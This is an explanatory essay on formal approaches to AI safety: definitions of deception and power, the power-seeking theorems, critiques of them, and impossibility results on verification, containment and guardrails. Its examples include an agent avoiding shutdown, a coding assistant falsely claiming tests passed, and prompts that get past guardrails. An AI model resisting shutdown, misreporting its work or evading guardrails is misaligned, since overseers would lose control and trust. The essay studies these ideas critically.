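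The over-optimisation experiments test Kosoy's claim more directly. Gao and colleagues extrapolated successfully from 1,000 answers to 60,000 using a formula they had found by trying several, with no theory to derive it from. Extrapolation without theory is therefore sometimes possible, and Kosoy's claim is too strong. But they could not tell from the fitted curve where it would stop applying. For that, they turned to a classification of the ways a proxy can fail, published by David Manheim and Garrabrant in 2018. One of its categories, in which an optimiser deliberately manipulates its proxy, gave them reason to expect problems that did not appear in their data.

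Tsimerman (2026), a Fields Medallist, argues in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics can help us understand the foundations of a technology precisely and reproducibly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more common in a model. The framework is meant to give researchers a common way to test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject, and its developers have checked it in experiments on several training set-ups. Two researchers who disagree about why a model cheats more after training can use such a framework to work out what each explanation predicts, then run the experiment.

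## Turning a safety concept into a definition

Nobody can prove that an AI system will not seek power until someone has defined power. In an early reply to Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies*, a reader agreed that alignment needs a mathematical mindset but thought that Garrabrant's concern with proof was closer to the mindset of a programmer or a security expert. The reader argued that mathematics is mainly about definitions, and that great mathematics comes from choosing a definition so well that the proofs become short.

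The essay's example is the topological space. People wondered for centuries what space was. The modern answer, which goes back to Felix Hausdorff, is a set of points together with a list of the subsets that count as *open*. The list must include the empty set, the whole set, the union of any open sets and the overlap of any two. A function from one space to another is *continuous* if, for every open set in the second space, the points that the function sends into it form an open set in the first. It then takes one line to prove that applying one continuous function after another gives a continuous function. For any open set in the third space, the points that the second function sends into it form an open set in the second space, and the points that the first function sends into that set form an open set in the first. The definition of continuity that students usually learn, which uses small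 distances, needs a longer proof and works only where distance is defined.

Probably nobody who wondered about space before Hausdorff had this definition in mind. The essay argues that this doesn't matter, because the definition's power shows what people should have meant. Bessis describes something similar in research in *The fall of the theorem economy*. The hard part of one result was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to state, and the rest more or less followed.

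Safety researchers have less freedom to redefine their terms. If they replace a vague idea of power with an exact one, the people who worry about AI systems taking control still have the vague idea in mind and need to know whether a theorem about the exact one is relevant to it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement *explication*. He wanted the new concept to be exact and fruitful, but also similar enough to the old one to take its place.

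### Trying out a condition

To define a word, one can start with cases that everybody classifies the same way and propose a condition that sorts them correctly. One then looks for odd cases that the condition gets wrong, repairs it, and tries to prove something with the result. After that, one has to check whether the theorem is still about what the word means.

A coding assistant clearly deceives its user if it reports that all the tests passed when it knows it never ran them, but not if it misread the results. These cases suggest that a system deceives a user when it asserts something it believes to be false. But this definition misses an assistant that truthfully says it ran the tests and leaves out that half of them failed. A broader definition would count any attempt to make the user believe something the system believes to be false. This covers the misleading report, but it also covers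 a bluff in a poker game that the user asked to play. Applying either definition to a neural network requires a way to tell what the network believes, and the broader one also requires a way to tell what it is trying to achieve.

A definition can also fail because everything meets it. Suppose we say that a system has a goal if its behaviour earns the highest possible score under some scoring rule. Any behaviour does so under a rule that gives every outcome the same score, so by this definition a falling stone has a goal. Excluding that rule barely helps, because we can write another that gives a point for doing exactly what the stone does. A useful definition has to restrict the rules, perhaps to simple ones, or require the system to reach the same result despite obstacles.

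### States, rewards and policies

Researchers have taken "power" through all of these steps. They started from the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals would find some of the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Sceptics suspected that its proponents were merely projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a version of the thesis they could prove.

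They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. How the agent arrived in its current state makes no difference to what happens next. A *reward function* *R* assigns a number *R(s)* to each state *s*, and a *policy* picks an action in every state. If the agent passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its total reward is

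*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value from any state. *V\*(s)* is the value of an optimal policy starting from state *s*.

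An agent with γ close to 1 cares about the distant future, which is different from being able to plan for it. Turner explained in a comment, under the name TurnTrout, that the theorems assume the agent works out the optimal policy for its reward function, whatever γ is.

### Power as average achievable value

Someone with money clearly has some power, because money helps with many goals, while someone in physical restraints clearly lacks power, because they can pursue very few. Both cases fit an established philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If a reward function represents a goal, *V\*(s)* measures how well an agent in state *s* can achieve it. One can therefore try defining the power of a state as the average of *V\*(s)* over many reward functions.

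This first attempt has two faults. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, which it can no longer affect, and the total usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues subtract the current reward and rescale the rest:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V\*(s)* − *R(s)*]

The average is over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions, and the capitals mark the technical term. The definition also gives sensible answers in other cases. POWER reaches its maximum in a state from which the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there. If an agent can step back and forth between two states, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards, so a patient agent (one with γ close to 1) loses almost no POWER by making a move it can undo.

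The definition gives an odd result if the distribution contains only a reward function that rewards being shut down, because the shutdown state then has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues accept this result and address it by proving theorems about what holds for most reward functions.

### A junction with two exits

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. One takes it to outcome A, where it stays forever. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can go to outcome B or C and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

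An agent that cares only about the long run will head for the outcome with the highest reward. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies past the junction two times in three. With nine outcomes past the junction instead of two, this would rise to nine times in ten. The agent goes that way more often because more of the outcomes are there, not because it values junctions or freedom in themselves.

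If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the POWER of each state is also easy to find. At A the agent can only collect A's reward, which averages 1/2. At the junction it can take the better of B and C, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. (This 2/3 is an average reward, and it would change with the distribution. The two-in-three chance would not.)

An impatient agent prefers the junction less often, because B and C are a step further away. It compares A's reward with 1 − γ times the junction's reward plus γ times the larger of B's and C's rewards. A's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it falls below any number *x* in that range with probability *x*. The probability that the agent prefers the junction is therefore the average of the weighted sum, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. This is 65% for γ = 0.9 and 50% for γ = 0.

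### The theorem and its symmetry condition

Real goals are not independent random draws, so Turner and colleagues replaced that assumption with a count of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to outcomes. Suppose a designer sets the rewards at 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. The agent will go to A, but in four of the six ways to assign these rewards to the three outcomes, the 10 lies past the junction. In the theorems, a preference holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments of its rewards strictly favour that preference as strictly favour the opposite.

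The main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Each policy eventually leads the agent to spend a certain fraction of its time in each state. Call such a set of fractions a long-run pattern, and let *D* and *D′* be two collections of patterns that the agent can bring about. The theorem has two conditions:

- *D* contains a copy of *D′*. That is, one can swap some pairs of states, leaving the others alone, so that every pattern in *D′* becomes a pattern in *D*.
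- The patterns in *D* and *D′* share no states with any other pattern that could be the best one for some reward function.

Then for most reward functions, in the sense just defined, the best pattern is at least as likely to be in *D* as in *D′*.

In the example, *D* contains staying at B and staying at C, while *D′* contains only staying at A. Swapping A with B turns *D′* into part of *D*. The proof uses the same swap. If an assignment of rewards makes A the best outcome, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes B the best. Different assignments remain different after the exchange, so at least as many assignments favour the junction as favour A.

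Such models often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going elsewhere. Most reward functions on the game's states favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's usual score.

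A related theorem covers every value of γ, but it requires the futures after the two actions to match step by step. The junction example fails this condition because A is one step away and B is two. Adding a waiting room in front of A would make the example meet it.

### What exact definitions let people check

Critics could test these claims with simple arithmetic, and one built a counterexample along these lines. Four rooms are connected in a row by doors that open only forwards. The agent can stay in any room indefinitely, and the last room is shutdown. Each room's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The largest of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so for a patient agent the first room has a POWER of about 4/5 and the second about 3/4. Staying in the first room therefore keeps more POWER. But a later room has the highest reward three times out of four, so leaving is optimal for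 most reward functions.

The theorem still holds, because it is about where agents end up, and they do end up in the larger set of rooms. But the example does not fit the paper's title, since most optimal policies in this building give up POWER at the first door. Turner and colleagues give their own example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They derive the stronger conclusion, that most reward functions favour the action with more POWER, for forks that commit the agent to one of two separate sets of outcomes. That conclusion does not cover this building, where staying in a room for one more step does not commit the agent to anything.

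In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner also softened an earlier version's claim that agents tend to seek control over the future. Turner had found that both sides of one equation depended on the same variable, and that the link was "a bit tautological". This circularity could easily have gone unnoticed in an informal essay.

### Whether POWER is power

People who worry about AI systems seeking power mostly worry about power over humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the argument for catastrophe needs much more than the claim that power is useful. It must also show that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad, for example, would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because of concern for other people, fairness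 and the law.

POWER measures how well one agent can achieve various goals, including generous ones. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they have not formalised when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has studied agents whose desires are random. According to *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few aims are convergent: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Disempowering humans might close off options, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to deal with. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on instrumental convergence, accepts that the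 strength of the biases Gallow describes is an open question.

### What the count leaves out

The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, one of which is shutdown. If rewards are independent, shutdown is the best outcome one time in three. Replace the shutdown state with eight connected states that the agent can never leave, in which it harmlessly counts sheep, and the best outcome is in this group eight times in ten. Thorstad calls such a place Dreamland and uses it to pose a dilemma. If most agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sensible agent would instead value the eight states about equally because they are so similar, then counting states is a poor way to predict which outcomes agents prefer.

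The second answer is surely right, because hardly any goal worth worrying about depends on which sheep the agent is counting. But we then have to weight reward functions by how likely they are to arise, and the map of states contains no information about that. Turner and colleagues note that some reassignments may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

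Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by reassigning its rewards. In one example, someone meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 ways of reassigning these values, a crime has the highest value. A kind person is still not lucky to be kind, because an ordinary upbringing could not easily have produced most of those 18 sets of values. Similarly, a trainer who wants an agent to quit a million-step game at step 436 can simply reward it for quitting then, however many other reward functions favour playing on.

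Thorstad's comparison assumes that training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's, which many alignment researchers doubt. Thorstad supports it partly by asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The model refused and gave good moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understands the objection, but weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do with access to real laboratories.

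### Trained systems and optimal policies

The theorems are also about optimal policies, and no trained system has one for any task as complicated as the real world. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued to Turner that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation, and that it resembles a cheat sheet with every answer more than it resembles skill. Turner replied that one can predict what a strong player will not do without knowing what the player will do. Someone who cannot predict Garry Kasparov's opening can still predict that he will not let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if avoiding shutdown obviously serves most goals, a capable agent should notice this even if it is far from optimal.

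In a sequel to the first paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They required only that the decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that changing the rewards, or some other setting, redirects its choices. According to Turner's summary on the website TurnTrout, the results cover agents that pick the best of a few random plans, agents that accept any option that is good enough, and even agents that minimise their expected score. At the junction, a rule might look only at the three rewards and ignore which outcome is which. Averaged over the six assignments, any such rule reaches each outcome a third of the time, so it goes past the junction two times in three, even if it always chooses the worst outcome. The theorem therefore applies without intelligence or good planning, but this also means that its conclusion comes almost entirely from counting outcomes.

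Turner later conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and called not listening a serious error. The deeper problem was that the model treats reward as what the agent is trying to get. In modern training, reward mainly sets how strongly each update reinforces what the network has just done, and a network trained in this way need not seek reward at all. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours" to the theorems because of this confusion. A footnote to the copy on TurnTrout describes both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. Counting has misled people about neural networks before. Far more functions memorise a set of examples than generalise from it, yet trained networks generalise.

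Turner still considers the results informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences, such as the number of diamonds or paperclips produced. The theorems don't establish whether training produces agents of that kind. They do give good reason to think that a machine could have cause to resist shutdown without humanlike ambition, because nothing in the junction example has any ambition. They should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often a particular language model will resist, since tests of that model are much better evidence.

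### Momentum or fitness

Turner and colleagues took optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for high intelligence. Ngo had already questioned whether there can be any exact theory of intelligence. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to a September 2018 post by Ngo. He used it to describe a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for both planets and billiard balls (at speeds well below that of light), and physicists can prove things about it. Biology makes little sense without fitness, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness from its basic traits, because that would require describing nearly the entire organism and its environment.

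Yet biologists have a useful mathematical theory that includes fitness. Suppose that in the presence of an antibiotic, resistant bacteria leave 1.1 descendants for every one that ordinary bacteria leave. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary bacteria by 1.1. If one bacterium in a million starts out resistant, resistant bacteria will make up half the population after about 145 generations, since 1.1¹⁴⁵ is about a million. A biologist can measure the 1.1 by growing the two kinds together, without deriving it from the bacterium's chemistry.

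Kosoy gave much the same answer to Ngo. Fitness is the expected number of descendants, a definition exact enough for mathematics, though its value in a real case depends on many details. Even momentum has no clear definition in some curved spacetimes in general relativity. She expects a simple theory of intelligence in general, just as there can be a simple theory of how planets form continents but no simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She thinks such a theory would help AI engineers in the way that complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, helps people who design algorithms. Engineers could use it to work out what kinds of guarantee are possible, but they would still have to write their own programs.

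One critic answered that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method of multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Methods that take about *n*^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about *n*^2.4 are far more complicated. The best algorithms for intelligence might likewise be too complicated to prove much about. Kosoy replied that mathematicians could still understand the problem as a whole, perhaps by finding a simple best method or by proving that better methods keep getting more complicated without end.

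A MIRI researcher accepted that rationality is closer to fitness but thought this was a poor reason to stop looking for a theory. The researcher argued that biologists before Darwin would have been right to want a theory of evolution, however messy fitness turned out to be. Ngo then narrowed the claim, saying that a concept can work well in ordinary cases but stop making sense at the extreme. Organisms can be more or less fit, but "perfect fitness" may mean nothing, and Ngo suspected the same of the perfect rationality that MIRI's theories often started from.

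Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would be useful for real AI systems. A programmer who writes "x + y" can ignore the circuits that do the adding, because the rule for addition is reliable enough to support many further layers. Shah thought that less exact theories support conclusions only about things close to them. Doctors can infer from evolutionary theory that overusing antibiotics breeds resistance, but he doubted that anyone could build the equivalent of a search engine on it. He expected any theory of rationality to be similarly inexact, and real AI systems to be several layers away from it. One reply was that a theory with known margins of error can support more layers than Shah thought, because engineers can design each layer to tolerate faults in the one below, as computers tolerate the failure of some transistors.

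Fitness is an untidy concept, but it works in population genetics because biologists can measure it and put the result into an equation that holds regardless of what produced that fitness. POWER has an exact definition but no comparable quantity that researchers can measure. Calculating it for a language model at work on someone's computer would require a complete list of the states the model could bring about and a probability distribution over the goals it might have, and nobody knows how to obtain either.

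## What impossibility theorems about AI safety show

Nobody can measure POWER in a real language model, but some theorems apply without measurements because they cover every possible program. Several researchers have used such theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Most of the proofs are short adaptations of results that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing published in the 1930s. What one of these theorems means for a real system depends on how it defines safety and on its *quantifiers*, words such as "every" and "some".

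No single procedure can correctly answer, for every program, whether it is harmful, which is what a useful checker would have to do. The order of the quantifiers matters, because for each program taken separately, some procedure does give the right answer. One procedure always answers "harmful", another always answers "harmless", and one of the two must be right about any given program, but that doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which.

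### Harm after halting

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the task of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, someone could write a program *D* that takes another program's code and uses the procedure to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. *D* then does the opposite, running for ever if the other program would stop and stopping if it would not. Given its own code, *D* would stop if and only if it would run for ever, which is a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist.

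Suppose a checker could determine whether running any given program will do harm. For any program *P*, we can write a new program that runs *P* in isolation, so that *P* itself can't do harm, and then deletes all the user's files. The new program does harm exactly when *P* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the deletion step. Using the checker on the new program would therefore determine whether *P* stops. No procedure can do that for every *P*, so the checker can't exist.

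For example, *P* could search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, and stop when it finds one. The new program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, so a checker would have to settle the conjecture to classify the program.

This argument rules out only a checker that always finishes and is always right. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be right whenever it gives a verdict. In a simple programming language where only one command can remove a file, a checker could approve only programs that don't contain that command. It would never approve a program that deletes files, but it would also fail to approve many harmless ones. Testers can also run a program and watch it. They will eventually see any harm it does, but if it keeps running harmlessly, they will never know when to stop watching.

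Henry Gordon Rice proved the general form in 1953. By *Rice's theorem*, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has a given property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof uses the same trick, with a new program that runs *P* first and then behaves like some program that has the property. The theorem applies to any definition of safety based on a program's behaviour, so choosing a different definition of harm won't make a universal checker possible. It doesn't apply to facts about the code itself, such as its length.

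### Superintelligence and laptops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made the best-known application of this argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Many programs are easy to check, so they needed a reason to think that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, would be hard to check. They assumed that it could run any program that any computer can, that its input could include any such program, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people.

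These assumptions don't require the machine to be intelligent. A laptop with unlimited memory and a command that switches off a hospital ventilator would satisfy them. The assumptions also describe what a machine can do, which doesn't determine what it will do. If a machine runs whatever program it finds in its input, no procedure can tell for every input whether it will do harm. But a machine that can run any program might still refuse all those that use the ventilator command, and someone might be able to prove that it always refuses.

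Their definition of containment is also stricter than the ordinary meaning of the word. A control strategy has to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. Keeping the machine permanently switched off doesn't count, because that also prevents harmless actions. The theorem rules out perfectly sorting harmful runs from harmless ones, but not a strategy that prevents all harm and some harmless work as well.

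In its press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society turned this into the claim that it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". Alfonseca and colleagues drew a much milder practical conclusion, that people would at best have to accept some rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. That rate could be as small as they liked but never zero, which engineers already accept for bridges and aircraft.

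### Systems that never make a false claim

Another theorem uses the word "safe" for something quite different. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, and they define three terms:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
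- A system is an *AGI*, short for artificial general intelligence, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI, as they define those terms. In the simplest version of the proof, a system *A* has to say whether programs stop. *A* always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. They construct a program *G* that runs *A* on *G*'s own code. If *A* answers that *G* stops, *G* runs forever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once.

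If *A* answered that *G* stops, the answer would be false, so a safe *A* never gives it. *G* therefore stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can use this reasoning to prove that *G* stops, but *A* can't give that answer, so it isn't an AGI. The argument needs trust because the human's proof assumes that *A* is safe.

Ann, a perfectly truthful person, would have the same difficulty with the sentence "Ann never asserts this sentence." If she asserted it, it would be false, so she never does, and the sentence is true. Anyone else who trusts her can say so, but Ann can't, however intelligent she is. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to prove humans superior to AI.

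The theorem shows that every safe and trusted system has a question it can't answer, but that question can differ from system to system. Developers could train a successor to answer the question about *G*, but the successor would then be unable to answer a new question about a program built around itself.

A version of the result holds even when the question is only whether a program stops within a time limit. For any limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that a person can prove, in a few lines, will not stop in time, but a safe and trusted system can't reach that answer in much less time than the limit itself. They also relax the definition of safety by letting the system give probabilities that need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. If the system always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

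Even the relaxed definition is about accuracy, which is very different from safety in the ordinary sense. An assistant that gives a terrorist correct instructions for making a nerve agent has made no false claim, and neither has one that silently wipes a disk. Yet a history tutor that once gets the date of a battle wrong is unsafe by the strict definition. The definition of AGI is just as strict, since one unsolved problem disqualifies a system. According to the theorem, a safe and trusted system must give up the ability to answer certain questions about programs built to contradict it. An assistant may well have to review software that calls the same assistant, but such software is rarely designed to do the opposite of what the assistant concludes. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that people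 could rely on other definitions in practice.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Someone might certify a system today and find that it has changed its own code tomorrow. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that a general system will stay safe as it changes. The argument uses a modification rule, which turns each program into a successor. The successor's behaviour depends only on the behaviour of the original program and not on how its code is written. The main theorem also assumes that

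- at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, and
- a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its successor.

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the modification will change its status as safe or unsafe. The theorem applies because keeping the same status is a property of a program's behaviour, and the silent program has this property while the safe program with the unsafe successor lacks it. The proof would also work if the silent program and its successor were both safe, so it does not depend on the perhaps odd choice to call a silent program unsafe.

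Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger corollary, that no algorithm can tell whether a program's successor will be safe even when we know that the current program is. This does not follow, because the difficulty in the theorem may come entirely from not knowing whether the current program is safe. The paper itself contains a counterexample, which it uses to show that the theorem's assumptions can all hold at once. In this example, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the modification keeps the answer to input 0 and removes all the others. Every successor is therefore unsafe, and an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right.

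The corollary does hold for some other rules. Suppose a system's answer to a certain input names a program, and its successor behaves well until that program would have stopped and badly afterwards. Predicting whether the successor is safe would require solving the halting problem. So for some ways of changing a system, no general method can predict whether it will be safe, which gives developers a good reason not to permit those changes.

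Gumbau Mezquita concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever", but defines a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction, so a person who can't rewrite their own brain would not qualify. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the theorem may not apply to a system that can make only certain permitted changes, though such a system loses some of its ability to improve itself. If a coding assistant learned new skills every day but the gatekeeper that approves its delete commands stayed the same, a proof about the gatekeeper would remain valid.

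### Guardrails and prompts

Developers give language models guardrails, which are filters and rules meant to block requests for things like malware or bomb-making instructions. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by one of its scientists and said that some prompt could make an AI system "disregard its rules" whatever guardrails it had. Help Net Security, a security news site, used the headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

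The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is about the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can always lengthen a forbidden request by adding harmless words. The proof then adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the shortest program that can print a given text.

For any limit on program length, such as a billion bits, only finitely many programs fit within it, and each prints at most one prompt. So infinitely many blocked prompts are too complicated for any program within the limit to print. Now consider a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular blocked prompt is this complicated, and then prints that prompt. Writing the number one billion takes only 30 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough limit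 the whole program is shorter than the limit. If it ever found a correct proof, it would print a prompt that no program so short can print. So no such proof exists, even though infinitely many blocked prompts are this complicated.

The unprovable truth is thus about how complicated a prompt is, and the guardrail already blocks that prompt. The theorem doesn't support the conclusion Vassilev draws immediately after it, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A bank's chatbot, for example, might accept three exact questions about opening hours and block everything else. As in the theorem, infinitely many of the blocked prompts are too complicated for a short program to print, and nobody can prove this of any particular one, yet no harmful prompt gets through.

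Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts up to some maximum length. In one of its two cases, every blocked prompt has a short program, so the statement that a blocked prompt has no short program is false. This false statement has no proof, and Vassilev's argument treats it as an unprovable truth.

If a chatbot will run any program that a user pastes in and do something harmful once the program finishes, the halting problem implies that no guardrail can block every harmful prompt without also blocking some harmless ones. Designers can choose to block too much, but this makes their system less useful.

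NIST used the proof to support its advice that organisations keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails continually, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The advice is good, but there is better evidence for it than the theorem. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Attacks succeed so often that someone who runs an ordinary chatbot should expect attackers to get through.

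### Programs built for checking

Soon after the paper on containment attracted press attention, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main point is that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers deal with particular ones. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, even if its author wrote it in a language that can express any program.

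Engineers can also write programs so that others can check them, and researchers have proved that an operating system works as specified. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and argued that such methods work only for very restricted programs, while a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would have to be too general for these methods. CSER answered that even an AI more capable than humans need not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

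The same answer applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026), which infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. A person with a pencil and enough time and paper can carry out any program, but people do things for reasons and we can often predict what they will do. CSER also warns that a system may be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice because it is so complicated.

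Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, base a design method on the reply. They start with a few components that provably have the desired property and a few ways of combining components that provably preserve it. Every system engineers build this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. The guaranteed safe AI programme also makes proof part of the design, seeking proofs of safety relative to a mathematical model of the world.

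Their main example is stopping. A basic neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Suppose we also have a *judge*, a program that always stops and correctly decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. We could then check the network by running it on every possible input and giving each output to the judge. This avoids the halting problem, but there are too many inputs to check in practice. A prompt of only 40 characters, at eight bits each, has 2³²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

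Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a stock answer that the judge accepts. Every final output then passes the judge, and nobody has to predict what the network will do. The hard part is then writing the judge, which must contain an exact definition of what people find acceptable.

Agents add another difficulty because they call a language model repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose forcing them to stop after a set number of steps. But a judge that looks at one output at a time could still approve a series of steps that are harmful only in combination. The researchers acknowledge that making a system stop does not make it aligned, so the word "resolve" in their title overstates their result, just as "cannot" does in the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

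Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system doesn't provide a guarantee for every finite system it might turn itself into. That is correct, but developers don't need to check all possible successors in advance. They can make the system wait while they check the next version, though for a large system the check may take far longer than anyone can wait.

### Networks that arrive finished

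Developers today train a language model until it scores well and then try to find out whether it is safe. They don't build it from components with proven properties, so they are checking a program that nobody designed to be checked. Checking even a single pass through the network is hard because there are so many possible inputs and no known structure that would let a proof cover most of them at once. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because a single pass always stops.

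The theorems become more relevant when the network works as an agent. CSER thought that designers could prevent an AI from running arbitrary programs, but people now use coding agents largely to run programs. If a user asks an agent to run a script and delete a folder when it finishes, no one can know whether the folder will be deleted without knowing whether the script stops. A time limit makes that question answerable, and a gatekeeper can protect the folder whatever the script does. Both protections come from the ordinary software around the network.

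Nobody will ever build a scanner that correctly reports, for every AI system, whether it is safe. It may still be possible to prove something useful about one particular network. CSER's comparison with Pythagoras' theorem gives some hope of this, but less than it gives for ordinary software. Programmers can usually reason about a program because a person wrote it for reasons others can follow, but nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network.

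## From a proof about a model to a claim about the world

A theorem about the safety of an AI system has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system meets its specification". The specification states exactly what the system must do or avoid. The assumptions cover everything the proof takes for granted, from how the hardware works to how users behave. To conclude that the real system is safe, one must also believe that the assumptions are true, that meeting the specification makes a system safe, and that the proof contains no mistake.

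### How much confidence a proof can give

Suppose an engineer thinks the assumptions have a 90% chance of being true, the specification an 80% chance of being adequate, and the proof a 99.99% chance of being correct. If the three are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9999, or about 72%. A perfect proof would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Raising the chance that the specification is adequate to 90% would bring the overall probability to about 81%, so the engineer should work on the specification next.

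Whether the failures are independent has a limited effect on the result. The chance that at least one of the three fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, 10% + 20% + 0.01% = 30.01%. All three therefore hold with a probability of at least 69.99%, however the failures are related. That probability is at most 80%, because the specification alone has a 20% chance of being inadequate.

The 72% is a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if an assumption is false. Newton's laws, for example, are only approximately true, but a proof that assumes them may still be good evidence about a real machine. If *q* is the chance that the system is safe when at least one of the three conditions fails, the overall probability is 0.72 + 0.28*q*. This is 86% for *q* = 0.5 and 97% for *q* = 0.9. But *q* may be much lower if an attacker or the system's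 own search targets whatever the assumptions left out.

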